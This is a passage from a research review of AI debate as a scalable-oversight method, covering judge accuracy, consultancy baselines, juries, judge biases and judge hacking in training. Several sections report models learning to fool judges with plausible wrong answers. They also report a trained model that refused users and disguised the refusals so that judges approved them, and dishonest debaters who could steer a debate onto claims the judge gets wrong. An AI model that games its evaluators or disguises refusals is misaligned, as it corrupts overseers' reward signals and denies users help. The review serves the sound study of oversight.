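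Second, the judge must check what the critic claims instead of just summarising it. One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found no mistake and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a test with three nodes and a requested total of 3, saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

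The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on a problem whose right answer for *n* = 0 is 1. The proposer's program printed 4, and the critic said that it failed in that case. The judge replied with a table that included a special rule for *n* = 0, which the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The three judges that benefited from debate checked the work themselves in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and Qwen3-4B also checked less often when there was a critic.

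No human checked these reviews, and the experiment included only five pairs of models. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary. Later figures also make it doubtful that the successful judges did much independent checking. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same project, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Cases that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the post concludes that much of the benefit likely comes from the judge rubber-stamping a more accurate critic.

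The first table of scores supports the same conclusion. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after debate was always within about three points of the critic's own score, so a supervisor who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments did not test that case.

### Why rebuttals made no difference

In all three successful pairs, the judge did about as well when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement as when it saw the full debate. The two versions produced the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge sees both.

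The result fits Kenton's finding that one round works as well as three, but it is awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on successive replies to expose a false claim. One possible reason is that these critics had little to gain from a longer exchange. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the correct grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's identical grid as a 7, and repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the row again. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, where debaters could learn to respond better.

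All of these debates are free-form, with no rules that force a debater to break its argument into parts that the judge can check. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### How much depends on the judge and the baseline

Elasky and colleagues also reran the verdicts for the first Qwen pair with a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model that had written the speeches. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

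Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in these reruns, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests, which led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions when it had no critic. So about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy baseline.

More text alone does not explain the remaining gain. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant with its own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

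### Objections to the score and to the critic

A commenter with experience of earlier debate experiments objected under the post that debate could score higher on macro-F1 even if the judge had learned nothing. Consultants tend to make a judge say "correct" too often, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40.

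Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite problem when most solutions are right. A judge who approved everything Opus 4.6 proposed would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They also calculated that, on code, random judges with the same approval rates as the real ones would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That is a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 they had measured.

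A further check used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that the judge approves minus the share of wrong ones that it approves. A judge that guesses scores zero on average, however often it approves. In the Gemini example above, J rose from 0.50 to 0.78. Accuracy also rose significantly in the three successful pairs, by 7.6 to 10.9 points. The score does have the weakness raised in the objection, but that weakness does not account for the result.

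The same commenter objected, more fundamentally, that a critic who may agree is not an adversary. The commenter called the set-up "just a scaffolded grader" (a grading model with extra steps around it) and said scalable oversight needs a test of the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate is not adversarial. They chose this design because open consultancy doesn't force anyone to defend a falsehood, and a fair comparison shouldn't either. For future training, they propose rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two disagree, giving nothing when both are right, and penalising both when they agree on a wrong answer.

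This objection limits what we can conclude from the gains. Elasky's models were following prompts, and nothing rewarded them for exposing a lie or for agreeing on one. The experiment shows that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but it does not test whether competition keeps a deceptive model honest.

Some judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the cooperative protocol did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check a consensus than to settle a sophisticated dispute, while a strong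 judge can learn from the conflict. But the two models may also agree on a wrong answer.

### A capability threshold, and results in mathematics

Elasky and colleagues revised their post in June 2026 to put more weight on the judge's general ability. They now proposed that debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of capability, which differs between domains. Below that level, judges summarise the critic's arguments and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they try to check them.

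The results on code are consistent with such a threshold. The judge that benefited from debate, Qwen3.5-35B, could solve 65% of the problems by itself, while the two that did not benefit could solve 59% and 52%. Across domains, though, a judge's solving ability predicts little about how much debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC puzzles and still gained 14 points from debate.

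A threshold also cannot explain why a stronger judge reduced the gain on code. The paper's first condition can, because a judge that is nearly as good as the critic benefits little from it. The two explanations are compatible if debate helps judges that can check an argument but are worse than the critic at assessing solutions. The paper's explanation is more practical for someone deciding whether to use debate, since they can test both the critic and the judge on sample problems beforehand.

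The revised post adds three pairs of models on mathematics problems, drawn from three collections of competition-level questions. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
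| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, which brings the total to five of eight. But they are comparing debate with consultancy, and every judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate was about five points better for the first pair, no different for the second and five points worse for the third. Much of debate's apparent benefit in mathematics therefore comes from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided explanation.

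The earlier paper left mathematics out because Elasky and colleagues found in pilot debates that marking only the final answer could hide whether the critic had done its job. In one debate, the proposer claimed that the answer to a problem about giving candy to 25 students was 300. The critic declared the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified, but the answer was wrong. In another, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without proof. If only final answers counted, the critic would be marked correct in the second debate even though its checking was just as poor. The paper recommends marking the reasoning against a rubric instead. The later mathematics results use final answers, so they measure whether the verdict matched the answer key, not whether anyone verified the proof.

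### What happens as the gap between models grows

A supervisor needs to know whether debate still works when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between a guard, who tries to reach the right verdict, and a stronger opponent, who tries to prevent it. They measure how each side's performance depends on a rating of the model's general ability. One of their four contests is debate on TruthfulQA, where the judge is the guard and the debaters are the opponents, in a set-up based on Kenton's.

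The judge did better as its general ability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed constant. Engels and colleagues expected this because a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. They consider the result promising, since a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

They then use such results to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four contests at a given gap in Elo rating, but success fell in all of them as the overseen system became stronger. The other contests were the deception game Mafia, finding backdoors hidden in code, and a war game.

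The encouraging result comes from one set of questions, and half of the TruthfulQA errors that Kenton's team examined came from ambiguous wording. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters will really oppose each other. If two very capable models colluded, the debaters' line might not be flat.

### Answer formats, faulty tests and easy benchmarks

Elasky and Nakasako had published mostly negative results on code and ARC-AGI three months before their paper with Goyal. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equalled it in four and beat it in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any speeches worked about as well as the best alternative, or better, in nearly every condition. The two studies' different results show how much the format and the benchmark can affect the outcome.

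In half of the earlier conditions, two debaters each wrote their own program, and the judge could approve both, one or neither. In multiple-choice experiments, at least one debater is always right, but when models write their own answers, both can easily be wrong. When both programs failed, GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini gave the correct verdict 62% of the time after two separate consultancies but only 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They later dropped this format because a debater whose score depends only on its own program has no reason to engage with the other.

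The answer key was also unreliable. The programs came from a cleaned version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks graded by running tests. One task asks for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge approved them, but they failed the test, so a reasonable verdict counted as a false approval. Elasky and colleagues later found at least one quality problem in 646 of the 1,140 original tasks, and attributed debate's very high rate of false approvals in the earlier study to such faults. They argue that faulty tests harm debate more than consultancy, since a critic can win by correctly predicting that good code will fail a bad test.

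Wrong labels do more harm on easy benchmarks. Suppose a proposer solves 95% of the problems, and 5% of the labels are wrong regardless of whether the solution is right. Half of the solutions marked as wrong are actually right. A perfect judge would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.81, and noise could hide a real improvement in judging. Easy benchmarks also give a critic too few errors to find. In the earlier study, both GPT-5-mini solutions were right in 82% of the rounds on code and 44% on ARC-AGI, and debate won only on ARC-AGI.

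Elasky and colleagues abandoned ZebraLogic, the first edition of ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+ because their models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. They rejected others, including APPS and Omni-MATH, because too many labels were wrong. As models improve, researchers need harder problems that still have reliable answers, which favours code, puzzles and mathematics that a machine can mark. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to work that a machine cannot mark, such as designing an experiment.

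## How the choice and design of the judge change the result

People who judge a debate about an obscure story have no opinion on the answer beforehand. They usually do have an opinion on public questions, and may accept weak arguments that fit it. Model judges have their own systematic errors, which a debater can exploit whether or not its answer is right. The same debate can therefore help one judge and mislead another.

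### People who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked each claim against journal articles. The team selected 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges from 650 candidates. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant assigned to one side, and answered again. The team ran 448 sessions of each kind.

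| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, mainly because consultants persuaded them to abandon right answers. This happened in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. In both groups, judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a consultant argued for the false one. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

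Judges were also less overconfident after a debate. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who gave every claim a 50% chance of being true would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Sceptics started nearly as accurate as the others, so their general scepticism had little effect on how they judged these claims. The experiment is therefore only a weak test of whether debate can overcome a strong false belief.

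In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the belief more closely to the question. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For one question, the false general belief is that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Someone who believes this is likely to think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. About half of the 507 participants started with a true general belief and half with a false one.

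Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The debaters saw no text that was hidden from the judges, so their advantage was their greater knowledge. Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could apply what they had learned from an earlier debate.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, *p* = 0.028), while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). With such a small sample, a final accuracy of 57.6% is still compatible with guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, so some of its 16-point gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. The gain across all three groups was about ten points, which is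 probably a better estimate of the effect.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic, to see whether the debate had changed their broader belief. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the debated question. The researchers infer that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance either, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be 13 points or more in either direction.

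Judges were right more often when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for more checking, but there may not be many confident ones. Only 27.6% of the verdicts had a confidence of at least 85.

### Models judging the same debates

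The study also had eight models judge its debates, and the table shows the five proprietary ones. In the "no assigned belief" condition, each model first answered from its own knowledge. In the other condition, the prompt assigned each model the true general belief half the time and the false one the other half. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | Assigned belief, before and after debate |
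|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B dropping the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

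The paper's title overstates the difference between people and models as judges, because the two groups started at very different levels of accuracy. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so most of the proprietary models could gain at most 15 points, while people could gain nearly 60. The models were also more accurate than people after the debate. Asking GPT-5.2 directly would have been a more reliable way to answer these questions than showing a person a debate.

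Assigning beliefs brings the models' starting accuracy down to about 50%, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may therefore have been unconvinced, or it may have been following the first instruction. The debate mostly pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it was assigned a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% when it was assigned a true one.

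The sample sizes aren't equivalent either. Each model gave about 200 verdicts, covering 100 questions in two speaking orders, while the human result comes from 92 different people. Adding more people would improve the estimate for people in general, but adding more verdicts from GPT-5.2 would make only that model's estimate more precise and reveal little about model judges in general.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why model judges gained so much more from debates about hidden stories. Khan and colleagues also found that people judged those debates more accurately than models did, although neither could have known the answers. In Rahman's study, however, model judges whose instructions gave them a human profile and matching beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy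 after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same kind of model without a profile. So there is no general answer to whether people or models judge debates better, and a developer would have to test the chosen judge on the relevant kind of question.

A judge may improve accuracy even if it is no stronger than the debaters. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had models argue about contracts with and without a judge model. Accuracy was higher with the judge in all three set-ups, each of which used the same model for the debaters and the judge. However, the comparison was with debate without a judge, which is a weaker baseline than direct answering.

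### Panels, votes and discussions

A majority vote of several judges can be more accurate than a single judge, and Condorcet's jury theorem describes when. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of seven 71%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majorities are right 35% and 29% of the time. Voting therefore increases accuracy when the judges are better than chance and reduces it when they are worse. It has no effect if they all make the same mistakes.

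Carro's human results fit this pattern. The team calculated how groups of its participants would have voted, rather than running a separate voting experiment. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest post-debate accuracy of any human protocol. But individuals in the discussion groups were already 63.0% accurate after reading the debate, so voting itself added little. Much of the 19-point gain reflects how inaccurate the group votes would have been before the debate.

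Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After the debate, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

Panels of models gave similar results, except when the judges had to agree on an answer. Most of these panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with true and false beliefs assigned so that one side had a majority of one. Voting after the debate gave 53.8% accuracy with three judges and 56.3% with seven, which was not a significant difference. Requiring three judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of this drop came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6%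 to 81.9%.

The exception was discussion among different models. Seven-judge panels drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic profiles, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the profiles and how much from the models.

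Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. In three-judge panels made up of copies of the same model, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. In panels of copies, minority judges with the correct belief gave it up more often than those with the false belief (26% versus 18%), even though the correct judges were more confident on average. The seven-judge mixed panels showed the reverse, with 11% of correct minority judges and 28% of incorrect ones giving up their belief.

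Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when both sides argue on equal terms, which would count against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They acknowledge that the models may simply have held on to the assigned false beliefs more firmly. For three-judge panels, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not significant once the team controlled for confidence.

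### Why a jury might resist a dishonest debater

The theoretical argument for juries, made in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), concerns judges' systematic errors. Carro and colleagues discuss and partly test the paper. In a recursive debate, as in the physics debates at OpenAI, the judge rules only on the last and narrowest claim. If the judge reliably gets a certain kind of claim wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards such a claim. The judge's average accuracy is then a poor guide to how the judge will rule in the debate, because the debater decides which claim comes up.

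A diverse jury could give the debater fewer errors to exploit. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 10% of claims. Their majority vote is also wrong about 10% if they all err on the same claims, but only 2.8% if their errors are independent. A debater skilled enough to find the remaining claims could still win. Voudouris and colleagues also expect juries to fail when their members share a bias. Carro's panels of copies did fail in this way, since a majority with the same false belief outvoted the others however large the panel was. Carro's study did not include the most relevant combination, a vote among diverse judges who face a debater searching for their weak points.

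Different models turn out to share many errors. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on whether a proposed solution matched a reference answer. The best single judge was 89.55% accurate. The best of ten three-judge juries reached 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points for three times the computation. Their formula for the variance of a vote's error explains the small gain:

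variance = ε(1 − ε)(1 + (*K* − 1)*c*) / *K*

*K* is the number of judges, ε is how often each one errs, and *c* is the correlation between their errors. With three judges, the variance falls to a third of a single judge's if *c* = 0 and does not fall at all if *c* = 1. Letting the judges discuss their verdicts was worse than voting. In every arrangement the researchers tried, accuracy ended 0.7 to 3.3 points below that of the strongest judge, apparently because judges that had been right could switch after seeing a confident wrong verdict. However, these judges could see the reference answer, which makes their task much easier than judging a debate without knowing the answer.

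### Order, length and style

Model judges have some biases unrelated to what the debaters argue. One is position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, such as first or last. The usual remedy is to run each debate twice with the sides in opposite order. If a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the two gives 70%. This stops either debater from gaining by its position, but it doesn't make the judge better at weighing arguments. A stricter version counts only verdicts that stay the same in both orders and treats the others as ties. Carro and colleagues presented all their debates in both orders. They also had the debaters speak simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

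Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Experimenters usually limit the length of each speech to counter it, and the same limit can apply to a critic in training. An equal limit removes the incentive to pad, but it can hurt the side that needs more space to explain its case, much as too few rounds hurt an answer that rests on many modest pieces of evidence.

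The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect accuracy. When Laddha's team told a judge to be lenient, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while that of Qwen3-14B changed by only 0.1 points. A developer can find this weakness by running the same cases under several sets of instructions.

People are also sensitive to presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four tendencies: clinging to first impressions, preferring longer arguments, trusting technical language or overlooking faulty logic. They rewrote the right side and the wrong side equally often. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, either original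 or rewritten.

Together, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tendencies ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant alone. The shift did not depend on whether the rewritten side was right, so training a model on these verdicts would reward the style whichever answer the model defended.

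The study may overstate how much this would matter in a real debate. The team kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and had moved none of them the other way. More importantly, it did not change the other side's speeches, so the result measures how easily style sways people when nobody challenges it. Debate relies on opponents to point out fallacies and meaningless technical terms, but here they could not respond to those added in the rewrite.

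### Judges that answer before they compare

False approvals, the errors that do the most harm in training, are also common. They made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied how false approvals increase when a model trains on a judge's approval, and found a simple change that prevents most of them.

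Zhou had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the answers it had approved. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by having it answer without extended reasoning. After training, the judge approved 94% of the answers, up from 72%. The share that were correct stayed at about 20%, so the model had become better at writing wrong answers that looked right to the judge.

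These answers also fooled judges from other developers. A panel of judges from three model families, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, still approved 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained the model against this panel, the figure rose to 73%. This is stronger evidence against juries than the small gains in *SLMJury*, because the model learned to produce errors that all the members missed. If every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, training can make a wrong answer plausible enough to fool them all, and counting their votes differently does not help.

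The judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems when told to work out each problem again and reject the answer if unsure. Zhou then required the same judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the proposed answer still in view, and the false approval rate fell to 1.2%. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, it then approved about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

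It is easy to see why this works. If the judge reaches its answer independently and approves only an exact match, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So

false approval rate ≤ 1 − share of the problems that the judge solves

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. The 71.9% under the earlier instruction is far above that, so the judge's recalculation cannot have been independent of the answer it was shown. When Zhou used the version that solves problems without seeing the answer as the training reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a false reward signal, but the model's accuracy did not change.

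This is only a partial solution for oversight. By the same formula, a judge that can solve 30% of the problems has a limit of 70%, which guarantees very little. It would also reject about 70% of the right answers because it could not reproduce them. Zhou found that in programming, too, the judge must be capable enough for the method to help. A judge model picked the best of 16 programs, and Zhou compared how often it approved its picks with how often they passed the tests. Writing its own program first cut the judge's excess approval from 38 to 23 points for an eight-billion-parameter model but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it does not work for essays or research plans.

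Debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone, so the judge must be open to changing its answer. Carro's model judges all answered before reading the debate, and several became less accurate afterwards. Answering first protects a judge only if it keeps that answer, in which case the debate makes no difference. Answering first is therefore most useful for checking the parts of a dispute that the judge can solve, such as a calculation.

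### Judges that reason before they score

A model judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Kenton and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not help their debate judges. In *SLMJury*, its effect depended on the subject. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with a verdict of at most ten tokens (roughly, short pieces of words). When a judge can see the reference answer, judging mathematics often means comparing two numbers, which takes little thought. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 did better when they could reason at length. With reasoning, one judge improved from 71% to 95% on a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

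A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples may not predict how it will behave in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that don't, using open-ended requests whose answers can't be checked automatically. They trained smaller Qwen3 models of both kinds to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they used as the standard. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores.

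On fixed examples, judges with and without reasoning scored almost equally well. The best judge with reasoning had an agreement score of 89.3 with the standard model, and the best without had 87.8. The difference was large when the judges were used for training. Models trained against judges without reasoning got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the standard model eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Models trained against judges with reasoning also scored highly with the standard model.

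The researchers read the outputs of the most successful of these models and found that it had learned to mislead the standard model too. It refused users' requests and surrounded the refusals with text that made them look appropriate. The researchers added warnings about this to the standard model's instructions several times, but it still approved the outputs. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, was also misled. As the judge of a public creative-writing benchmark, it preferred this small model's outputs to the baseline system's about 90% of the time.

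Reasoning therefore made the judges harder to exploit in the ways that worked on simpler judges, but training produced an exploit that worked on stronger judges as well. The result also shows that measuring progress with another model can be misleading. If the researchers had looked only at the standard model's scores, they would have concluded that training against reasoning judges had worked.

### The judge's ability and the pace of judge hacking

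*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* links judge hacking to the gap in ability between the judge and the model it supervises, and predicts that hacking will get worse when the judge is weaker. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether this gap or the judge's own ability matters more. Their effects are hard to separate because replacing a judge with a better one changes both. Wang therefore trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against several judges in 12 pairings, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges.

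The models answered GSM8K problems and earned a reward when the judge thought the answer was right. Wang measured how much of the judge's original resistance the model had overcome:

fooled share = (false approval rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

For example, a seven-billion-parameter judge approved 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. The fooled share is this increase divided by the share of wrong answers the judge rejected at the start, which is 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. For a three-billion-parameter judge of the same family, the false approval rate rose from 27% to 86%, so the fooled share was about 0.81.

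One planned comparison went against the gap explanation. The three-billion-parameter judge was six times the size of the smaller model, and the seven-billion-parameter judge was five times the size of the larger one. If the size gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the three-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled share of one half. It took about 26 training steps, while the seven-billion-parameter judge took about 90.

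Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero. But Wang notes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Size also did not reliably predict a judge's resistance, since judges with seven or eight billion parameters from three developers ended with fooled shares between 0.37 and 0.85.

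Even the strongest judge made basic mistakes. In one problem, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge approved. Across the 12 pairings, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained about five points but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge was not the only obstacle for the smaller model.

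In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model it supervised, whereas scalable oversight is about the opposite situation. In the remaining pairing, the judge was less than half the model's size, and the results showed no sign that the gap mattered. But the comparison judge had already been almost completely fooled, so this judge could hardly have done worse.

All the judges in these training experiments assessed answers without arguments from an opponent. A second model may make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a deliberately weakened judge given a solution, a criticism and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge given only the solution and the criticism.

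## Group discussion among models without a judge

Because judges make so many mistakes, one option is to have models discuss the question as a group without a judge. Success then means more accurate answers, since there is no verdict to score.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version that most later work builds on:

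1. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote among the last answers decides.

In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reached a total of 225 gems by guessing, while another correctly calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595. After reading the second agent's answer, the first corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it accepted 595.

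Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. Their tests used 100 questions each for arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. They also had the agents write short biographies of computer scientists, and used ChatGPT to compare the biographies with known facts.

| Task | One agent | One agent revising its own answer | Vote without discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
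| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |

### How much a vote achieves without discussion

Taking a majority vote among three agents can raise accuracy even if they never communicate. If each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

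A discussion also produces more answers than it has agents. For example, three agents who each write three answers produce nine. If each answer were right 60% of the time, a majority vote among nine independent answers would be right 73% of the time. A discussion that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would therefore beat a single agent but do worse than that vote.

Du's results only partly address this objection. Discussion scored far higher than the vote on arithmetic, but four points higher on GSM8K, which is about the standard error of either score. The vote also used half as many answers as discussion did. Du and colleagues left out the vote on MMLU because they thought individual responses were hard to compare, although MMLU is multiple choice, which makes voting easy.

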